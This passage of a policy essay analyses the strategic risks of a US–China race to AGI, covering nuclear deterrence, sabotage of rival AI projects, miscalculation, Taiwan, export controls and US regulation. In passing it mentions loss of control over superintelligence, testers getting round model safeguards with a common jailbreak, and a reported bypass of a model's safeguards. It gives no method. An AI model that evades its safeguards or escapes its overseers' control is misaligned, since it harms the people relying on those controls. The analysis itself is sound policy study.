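| What AGI might do | Countermeasures Fearon suggests |
|---|---|
| Find submarines, bombers and mobile launchers | Decoys, random movements, bombers kept in the air, buried weapons |
| Intercept missiles | Missiles that change course unpredictably, undersea drones, bombs smuggled in beforehand |
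| Break into command systems | Disconnecting them from outside networks, strong encryption, random codes printed on paper |

Having many launchers favours the defender, because an attacker must destroy all of them. If there are 100 launchers and each attempt to destroy one succeeds independently with a probability of 99%, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. To get it above 90%, each attempt must succeed 99.9% of the time, and a single surviving missile could still destroy a city. Real failures would not be independent, because one bad sensor or faulty program could spoil many attempts at once. Nobody could measure this risk beforehand, because the whole attack can't be rehearsed on a real opponent.

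Fearon also argues that a huge economic lead would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. If he is right, coming second in a race to AGI is much less dangerous than many people fear, and countries that fall behind have less reason to attack the leader.

This argument is weakest on timing. Hiding more weapons or rebuilding command systems could take years, while Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fearon replies that the attacker would also need time to build factories and train people to use the new weapons. This seems convincing for drones and missile defence, but less so for cyberattacks, which need few factories. Fearon admits he does not know whether AGI could disable an opponent's military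 networks without warning. He also concedes that an AI able to control generals' minds would defeat his countermeasures, though he considers this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues are more agnostic about superintelligence. They compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

### Why a false fear is dangerous

A country could start a war because it wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to fail. Suppose leaders in a crisis put their loss at 100 if the enemy strikes first, 80 if they strike first themselves, and zero if nobody strikes. They do better to wait unless they think an enemy attack is more than 80% likely. If they come to believe, even wrongly, that AI has made a first strike much more effective, so that their loss from striking first would be only 40, they would strike if they thought an attack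 was more than 40% likely. The enemy can work this out, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, but accepts that such mutual fears could be dangerous in an intense crisis. Some of his countermeasures would also be alarming. He mentions that missiles could receive all their instructions before launch, which would protect them from hackers but make them impossible to call back. Hiding a nuclear bomb in a rival's port would alarm the rival's government if it found the bomb. So even if AGI never defeats nuclear deterrence, efforts to protect deterrence from AGI could make war more likely.

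### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

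The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains the logic of MAIM. A state that builds a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and knowing this should deter the state from starting. MAIM is attractive because it could slow a race even between states that do not trust each other.

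For mutual sabotage to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building, stop it, know which step would provoke an attack, and keep an attack from growing into a war. Critics have challenged all four conditions. These critics include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND; David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

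Detecting a rival's project may be the easiest condition to meet, at least for China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI closely, because American developers probably lack the security to keep Chinese spies out. But it also notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might know what American developers are doing and still not be alarmed. The United States may find it harder to monitor Chinese projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr considers intelligence about a rival's AI too unreliable to base an attack on.

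Stopping the project would be harder. Mazarr thinks an attacker might have to hit hundreds of targets. Even a very successful attack might not delay the project for long, because the defender would rebuild. If a country's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a takeoff, it adds as much in the next six months as it already has. A country that lost 90% of its compute could therefore recover in less than six months, provided its suppliers kept delivering chips and it had somewhere to put them. Destroying chip factories would cause a longer delay, but it would widen the war and do little about chips already in use. Bombs also would not destroy what the researchers had learned.

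A short delay could still be valuable in a close race. If China were three months behind, delaying the United States by six months would be enough for China to overtake it. But the United States would presumably retaliate against Chinese data centres. Both countries would then have lost time, and neither would have much reason to stop racing.

The third condition is a clear red line. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI that does AI research with little human help, since this could start an intelligence explosion. But companies approach that point gradually. Judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic, the leading American developers are already part of the way there, and no state has bombed them. Abecassis wants earlier and clearer red lines, because a project that crossed a late one might finish before anyone could respond. A state would find it harder, though, to justify going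 to war over a system that has not yet done anything alarming.

Controlling escalation may be the hardest condition to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree on a ladder of responses and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would not prevent misunderstandings. If a cyberattack cut the power to both a data centre and a military base, the victim might think a larger attack had begun. Mueller notes that many forms of sabotage are hard to trace, which makes them safer to carry out and harder to deter by threatening retaliation. A state that had been sabotaged might also blame the wrong country.

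In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats stabilising. Sabotage also does not have to be certain to deter. A government might hesitate to start a reckless project if it thought there was a one-in-four chance of sabotage, even if the sabotage could only delay the project.

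That is a fair reply to the claim that MAIM could never deter anybody, but it does not show that MAIM would be stable. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait to see whether the other side attacks, because its weapons will survive. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to sabotage a rival's project, so it has to act on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, it has attacked a nuclear power needlessly. A state that expects sabotage may also hide its best projects and hurry them, which is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to achieve.

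Some of MAIM's critics want to make sabotage fail. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to deter attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. In the rough rule above, this lowers s. But the more resilient a project is, the less its developers need to fear MAIM, so a government can't fully pursue both strategies. Resilience seems safer if the main worry is war, but it has a serious drawback if the main worry is a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence, because it would protect that too.

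### When both sides expect to win

War damages both sides, so two states can usually do better by settling a dispute than by fighting over it. Miscalculation can prevent a settlement. Suppose two states both want something worth 1 to each of them, a war would do 0.15 of damage to each, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to get 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from a war and will reject any smaller share. Two shares of 0.55 add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. If each put its chance of winning at 60%, both would accept 0.45, and a deal would be possible.

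AI could make such disagreements more common, because its capability is hard to measure and the two sides may judge its military value differently. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Its rival would know, but could not reveal this without exposing the hackers. In a crisis, leaders would also have to deal with large amounts of AI-generated data and perhaps fakes spread by third parties.

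Nuclear weapons strongly discourage war. In the example, if a war would do each side damage worth at least half of what is at stake, there is some deal both would accept, even when both are certain they would win. An all-out nuclear war would do far more damage than that. The danger is greater in a limited conflict, where leaders think they can win quickly and keep the damage down. Fearon also notes that cyberattacks could make both sides less confident, because neither could be sure that its own systems would work. This doubt would discourage any complicated operation, including a surprise attack.

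In her contribution to the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger of miscalculation makes the long, murky period before AGI arrives the riskiest time. She concludes that a faster race could be safer if governments could watch each other's progress. She assumes that companies and states would reveal enough about their tests and computing power, but a race gives them reasons to hide this information. Brundage expects speed to lead to corner-cutting and crises. The case for openness is good, but it does not depend on speed. A slower race with the same openness would give states more time to act on what they learned.

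### Less time to decide

Automation could speed up a conflict until leaders could no longer control it. Brundage describes a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. One side's system detects a threat and moves forces or launches a cyberattack. The other side's system treats this as an attack and responds, and the exchange escalates before anyone understands what started it.

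Governments would have to give machines the authority to act before machines could start a war by accident, and they say they won't do this for nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and the two countries reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it unlikely that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. Mueller cites strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident, but past wars offer no evidence about forces that react faster than people can.

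Some nuclear states may be less cautious. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand", which could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, since it would reassure them that they could still retaliate. This is one way falling behind in a race could make a country more dangerous.

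A human who makes the final decision may still depend heavily on a machine. Futurism quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command. A senior official told Politico that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. Both statements can be true, since a president could have sole authority to launch but only ten minutes to decide, based solely on an AI system's summary of the warning data.

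Even an accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day in a crisis is one in 10,000, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm would then have only about a 9% chance of being real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a reported American missile launch was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. AI might filter out more errors than older systems, but it could also miss something that a person would notice, and an enemy could try to deceive it.

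Only part of this danger comes from a race to AGI. Armies would automate drones and air defence even if nobody believed in AGI. A race would probably make them do it sooner and with less testing, especially if each side feared that the other's machines would react first.

### Taiwan

The United States and China could fight over Taiwan even if neither believed in superintelligence. China claims the island, and the United States arms it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips and supplies the American laboratories, while export controls keep many of these chips from China.

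A race could turn this dispute into a war if Beijing came to believe that American AI would soon give the United States a lasting military advantage. It might then decide that its chances of taking Taiwan would only get worse. Because China has limited access to the best chips, a blockade that stopped their production might hurt America's AI industry more than China's. Washington would have more reason to defend Taiwan, because its lead in AI would depend on the island's chips. A blockade might lead to fighting at sea, then to missile attacks on American bases in the region, which Fearon describes as already vulnerable. Mueller notes that once a war had begun, either country might attack the other's AI industry, even though the war was not about AI.

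The weakest step in this argument is the idea that China could win the race by attacking Taiwan. TSMC's factories need foreign machines, materials and expertise, so China might capture them but would struggle to produce chips. American companies would keep the chips they already had, while China would lose foreign trade and whatever Taiwanese chips it still obtained. An AI race is therefore unlikely to be China's main reason for an invasion. But China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the race, and if its leaders were already close to invading, the race might be enough to lead them to do it.

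A war over Taiwan would be an economic disaster for the EU even if no European country fought in it. ASML could sell its lithography machines to new factories elsewhere, but those factories would take years to build.

### Whether AGI could make peace easier

AGI might also remove some causes of war. Kreps suggests that it could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect each side and warn leaders that a rival might misread their next move. If both governments used similar simulations, they might agree on the likely consequences. Rendall and colleagues mention that faster economic growth could ease tensions over scarce resources, and that AGI might help states make promises they could not break. Such promises would address a basic problem in preventive war, which is that a rising power cannot prove it will behave well once it is stronger.

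These benefits depend on both sides trusting the AI. A Chinese general would have little reason to believe an American simulation that showed China should back down, and there have been too few nuclear crises to test the AI's forecasts. The help would also come only after AGI was built, so states would have to get through the most dangerous part of the race, when they fear falling behind, without it.

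## The case for racing to win, and the replies

People who want the United States to race rarely deny that AGI could be dangerous. They argue that somebody will build it anyway, and that war, tyranny and loss of control are all less likely if America builds it well before anyone else. The best-known version is *The free world must prevail*, an essay from the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. American officials and the heads of AI companies have since made similar arguments, though some of the company heads now also want to slow down.

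### The argument

At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

- AGI is coming, whoever builds it.
- The first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage over the rest.
- It matters greatly which country that is.
- Racing makes it more likely that the better side wins.
- The winner can spend part of its lead on making AGI safe.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead could mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

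He fears a Chinese victory mainly because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots would obey, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent.

The last step is meant to answer people who worry about safety. In a close race, neither side dares to slow down. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but a country with a two-month lead could not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck, basically nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) therefore calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, several times the present one.

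Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty would work instead. He argues that Cold War arms control worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more gained little. If a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

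### Whether AGI is coming anyway

The claim that AGI is inevitable is much stronger for companies than for states. Several American and Chinese companies are trying to build it, and none of them could prevent it by stopping alone. But the Chinese government is probably not racing to AGI, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that American racing could lead it to start, by convincing it that AGI is a real prize and that mutual restraint is hopeless. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner's essay describes.

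How soon a rival builds AGI also depends on the leader's pace. In Gan's two-country example, the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down when the leader does. A rival may still build AGI if the leader doesn't, but it might take much longer.

*Against racing to AGI* does not address what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. This is a large gap, because many advocates of racing believe they are in that situation. The paper argues that nobody is ever certain to race, which is reasonable but will not satisfy a government that sees a 90% chance of its rival racing.

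Another argument for speed would apply even without a rival: AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay postpones those benefits. If the benefits would last a century at a steady rate, a year's delay would lose about 1% of them, while an existential catastrophe would lose them all. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Someone who will die of cancer next year could reasonably disagree, since the delay might mean a cure comes too late for them.

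### How long a lead would last

A lead in AI might not produce dominance even if AGI is very powerful. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. An AI might overwhelm a country whose AI was fifteen steps behind, but not a country one step behind. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. Anthropic argues for an American lead but says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

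Theft could erase a lead quickly. A common scale for the security of AI companies has five levels, and only the top one protects against the best-funded operations of the most capable states. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the companies are generally at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is weak, and warned in 2024 that unless it became much tighter, the key breakthroughs behind AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders can't tell how much has leaked, because a lab that publishes its own ideas and trains on a rival's outputs may look much like one that has stolen secrets.

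He wants to lock down the laboratories. That would help, but *The Manhattan Trap* notes that even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and that cutting researchers off from the internet and watching them closely would drive some of the best away. Gathering the work in one secure place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Racing gains a country little if spies can steal its work, because its rivals keep pace. But security good enough to stop the spies gives a rival that expects to lose more reason to attack. The paper presents this as a dilemma, but a country could protect its models well enough to delay thieves without convincing Beijing that it was about to be defeated.

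Companies can also give a lead away by releasing open-weight models. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so the United States loses less of its lead this way than it might through theft. Chinese open-weight models matter more, because they limit what a lead over China can achieve. They are a few months behind the frontier, so an American company that spends six months making a model safe against misuse may find that terrorists can already download something similar. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, which would make a lead more useful for preventing misuse.

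### Whether a leader would stop to use its lead

Racing ahead and then pausing could in principle be safer than moving steadily. Suppose, for illustration, that America would reach AGI in 24 months at its normal pace and China in 27. If America sped up and came close to AGI after 18 months, it would have nine months to work on safety before China caught up, instead of three. Those months might also be more productive, because researchers could study a nearly finished AGI and use it to help with the research.

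This works only if China does not speed up too. If it copied enough to stay three months behind, it would reach AGI after 21 months. America would again have a three-month lead to use, and everyone would have six months less to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Laws and treaties also take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little.

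The plan also depends on the leader stopping. In September 2026, American leaders had a chance to give up some of their lead. On the 12th, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, and he asked companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump called the danger "a hoax" and said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that David Sacks, his former AI czar, replied that the leading companies could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence.

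An advocate of racing could answer that a lead of a few months is too short to allow a slowdown, so America needs a longer one. But Trump did not say that he would slow down with a longer lead, and the people Qian interviewed in Washington could not say how long a lead would be enough. Rendall and colleagues similarly criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the government would treat safety as an important goal. According to Quartz, a January 2026 essay by Amodei argues that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, the country in the lead cannot be trusted to do so either.

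### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the main assumptions behind racing and argues that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one country defeat every other, then:

- Rivals have reason to go to war to stop it.
- Losing control of it would be catastrophic, because something that can defeat every army can also defeat its owner's. Losing control is also more likely, because an advantage this large probably requires AI to improve so fast that rivals cannot keep up, and safety researchers could not keep up either.
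- Whoever controls it could take over their own country as well.

A country has to get past all three dangers to win in any useful sense. If its chances of getting past each one were 90%, 80% and 80% (invented figures), it would get past all three only 58% of the time, even if it was certain to finish first.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state might still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building is the better choice. But both countries would be better off if neither built it, so the example supports finding out whether China would hold back.

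This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who believes in a sudden and decisive advantage. It is weaker against a more modest case for racing. Someone who expects AI to give America a useful but limited edge, for example in cyber defence, need not expect that edge to start a war or make a coup easy. But a limited edge is also worth less, so it cannot justify large risks with safety.

### Domination by the winner

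A race could end in catastrophe even if AGI did exactly what its owners wanted. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, and an obedient AI would make one easier to create. Alignment research reduces the danger that AI seizes power, but does not by itself stop people from using AI to seize it.

Aschenbrenner's account of how a dictator could become impossible to remove does not depend on communism. A president, a general or the head of a company could use obedient robots and AI surveillance in the same way. Most advocates of racing see this danger only in a Chinese victory, and Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would prevent such a takeover in the United States. *The Manhattan Trap* replies that checks and balances work only if no branch of government can overpower the others, and that a hurried, secret project would give courts, legislators and voters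 little chance to set limits.

Company leaders have begun to worry about this too. Altman wants a middle path between losing control to AI and letting one company, person or country gain too much power. In his January essay, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worries about autonomous weapons mainly because too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

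An AI could be built to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier should, but it would take time to decide which orders count as unlawful and to check that nobody had added a secret exception. Elections, courts and a free press probably still make an American winner less likely to become a permanent tyranny than a Chinese one. The difference is smaller than with an ordinary technology, because superintelligence might let a government ignore all three.

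### Whose victory China and Europe would trust

China's leaders have little reason to find an American victory reassuring. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Chinese strategists want both sides to remain vulnerable to each other, which a decisive American advantage would prevent.

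Chinese commentators also distrust American calls for restraint. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China and preserve American dominance. They have a point, since Amodei wants to keep the American lead and tighten chip controls while the companies slow down. According to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, Xi Jinping told the BRICS summit in New Delhi that countries should promote open source and cooperation, and he mentioned a proposed global pact on governing AI. His position is also partly self-interested, because open source suits a country that is slightly behind.

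Europe doesn't fit neatly into either side's argument. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments responded to Amodei by saying that halting AI was not an option. They are American allies, and most Europeans would presumably prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. But the EU also wants AI that does not depend on foreigners, and it would have little influence over a dominant America. It would share the danger of a race that it has little chance of winning.

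There is some evidence that a Chinese victory would be riskier for reasons other than politics. Anthropic cites an American government test in which testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards. A 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the figures are not its own. They are more relevant to misuse than to losing control of a superintelligence, for which no laboratory has a good plan.

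### When racing would be worth the risk

A simple sum shows how much danger a country should accept. Give its own safe win a value of 1, a rival's safe win a value of v, and an existential catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose that without racing, the country has a 50% chance of finishing first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Its expected value is

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v).

If racing raises its chance of finishing first to 80% and the risk to r, its expected value is

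(1 − r) × (0.8 + 0.2v).

With v = 0.5, not racing is worth 0.675, and racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − r). Racing is therefore the better choice only if r is below 25%. The table shows this threshold for other values of v and for a race that raises the chance of winning by less.

| Value of a rival's safe win | Racing raises the chance of winning to 80% | Racing raises it to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 43.8% | 25% |
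| 0.5 | 25% | 15.6% |
| 0.9 | 12.8% | 10.9% |

Much of the disagreement about racing is about v, the value of a rival's win on a scale where extinction is 0 and one's own win is 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that v is below zero. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which implies that v is positive even when the rival is Nazi Germany. One way to read v = 0.5 is that a rival's win has an even chance of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, and is otherwise as good as one's own.

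The rival's response matters just as much. If the rival races in response and the odds return to 50%, any added risk makes racing the worse choice. Racing looks better if the rival was going to race anyway. Suppose holding back would then leave a country with a 20% chance of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, and joining the race would restore even odds. With v = 0.5, joining is the better choice as long as the total risk of catastrophe stays below 36%. Since the rival is already causing much of the danger, the risk might well stay under that limit if the country joins.

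Gan's estimates suggest that a race could easily exceed these limits. In the lower-risk version, racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, compared with 3.8% under a common rule. With the same odds of winning as before, racing is the better choice only if v is below about 0.36. In the main example, where the risks are 75% and 6%, it is the better choice only for someone who thinks a rival's victory would be considerably worse than extinction. Gan modelled companies in one country, so these figures only illustrate the calculation.

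The calculation also assumes that a country's own victory is good for its people. Suppose that a win leads to permanent tyranny at home 10% of the time without a race and 30% of the time after a hurried, secret race, and that such a tyranny is worth 0. With v = 0.5, racing is then the worse choice even if it adds no other danger. People in third countries should also accept less risk. A European who valued an American win at 0.6 and a Chinese one at 0.5 would want America to race only if the risk stayed below 14.7%, compared with 25% for the American.

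### Chip export controls

Export controls could lengthen America's lead without making anyone build AGI faster, so they appeal even to people who dislike racing. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor under American control in the gap with China.

The controls have made chips scarce in China. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories also say that a lack of compute is one of their main constraints.

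It is less clear how much the controls have lengthened the lead, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. The best Chinese models are still only months behind. Anthropic blames this on smuggling, loopholes and Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs, and thinks closing these routes could produce the 12-to-24-month American lead it describes. Compute may also matter less for following than for leading.

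One of the largest loopholes let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, less than 1% of the number planned for one European gigafactory. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers also needs permission, even for chips it already has, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

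The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely smuggling routes. But officials will judge applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also drops a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to tell how it has affected Chinese AI.

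China has responded to the controls by trying harder to make its own chips. America allows it to buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few. He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Anthropic points out that China began its big chip programmes years before the controls, so it would have wanted independence anyway. Still, the controls make independence more urgent, and if China achieves it, America loses its leverage. Controls therefore make more sense if AGI arrives in two or three years than if it arrives in 2050.

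The controls did not prevent a small agreement in November. The government issued the rule as Trump was leaving for Asia, and within days he and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But that agreement does not commit either country to slowing down. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, to avoid a "blow up" with China, might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The administration evidently thinks that controls can harm diplomatic relations.

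Controls probably make a deal to slow down harder to reach, because they reinforce Chinese suspicion that calls for restraint are meant to contain China. They could also make such a deal easier to keep, because a follower with less compute would need longer to catch up if it cheated, and in Gan's model that makes cheating easier to deter. An American government that wanted a deal could offer to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify, though it would then give up part of its compute advantage.

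## What each bloc can do without a treaty

The United States, China and the EU can each make a race to AGI less dangerous without waiting for the others to agree. A government can reduce what developers gain by hurrying, or it can reduce the danger at a given speed, for example by requiring better tests. So far the three blocs have focused almost entirely on the second approach.

Gan's model of three racing laboratories suggests that reducing the reward would achieve more.

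| Change | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every laboratory doubles its safety research, from 5% to 10% of compute | 59% | 68% |
| Safety research produces 25% more knowledge per month | 61% | 66% |
| The reward for speed halves | 8% | 49% |

When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories speed up, because another month of delay then benefits them less. If they had kept to their old speed, the better research would have lowered the risk to 63%.

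By Gan's formulas, a government could halve the reward by taxing away two thirds of the commercial leader's extra profit. It could also make switching between AI services so easy that a head start counted for half as much. The EU's Data Act already makes it easier to change cloud providers, but no bloc has used either method to slow a race. The 49% depends on Gan's assumption that competition for the prize explains most of the hurry. A domestic tax also would not slow foreign companies.

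### American control over releases

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models that could help with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

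Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown. It restored access to Fable 5 after 19 days, having agreed to conditions that included coordinating with the government on future models.

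On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that these steps amount to licensing. He made the same case in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare). His argument seems right in practice, since a company that has just seen a rival lose its main product overnight is unlikely to refuse a government request.

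This system does little to slow the race. If every company waits 30 days, they still finish in the same order, so each has as much reason to hurry as before. A laboratory can also keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The review can reduce misuse, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. But outsiders can't judge how well it works, because the government has not published the framework it reportedly finished in August. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy too.

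Still, the Fable 5 episode is evidence that the US government will hold back an American model when it sees an immediate danger, even though it talks about winning the race.

### State laws and Congress

State laws regulate more of what happens inside AI laboratories. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's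 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws may make AI development less dangerous at a given speed, mainly by making problems harder to hide. They do not limit that speed, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with what a company could gain by winning the race. The Illinois audits may also come too late if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

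The Trump administration has tried to stop such laws. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That provision matters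 most for the race because it could apply before a dangerous model reaches the public. Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

### The White House Accord

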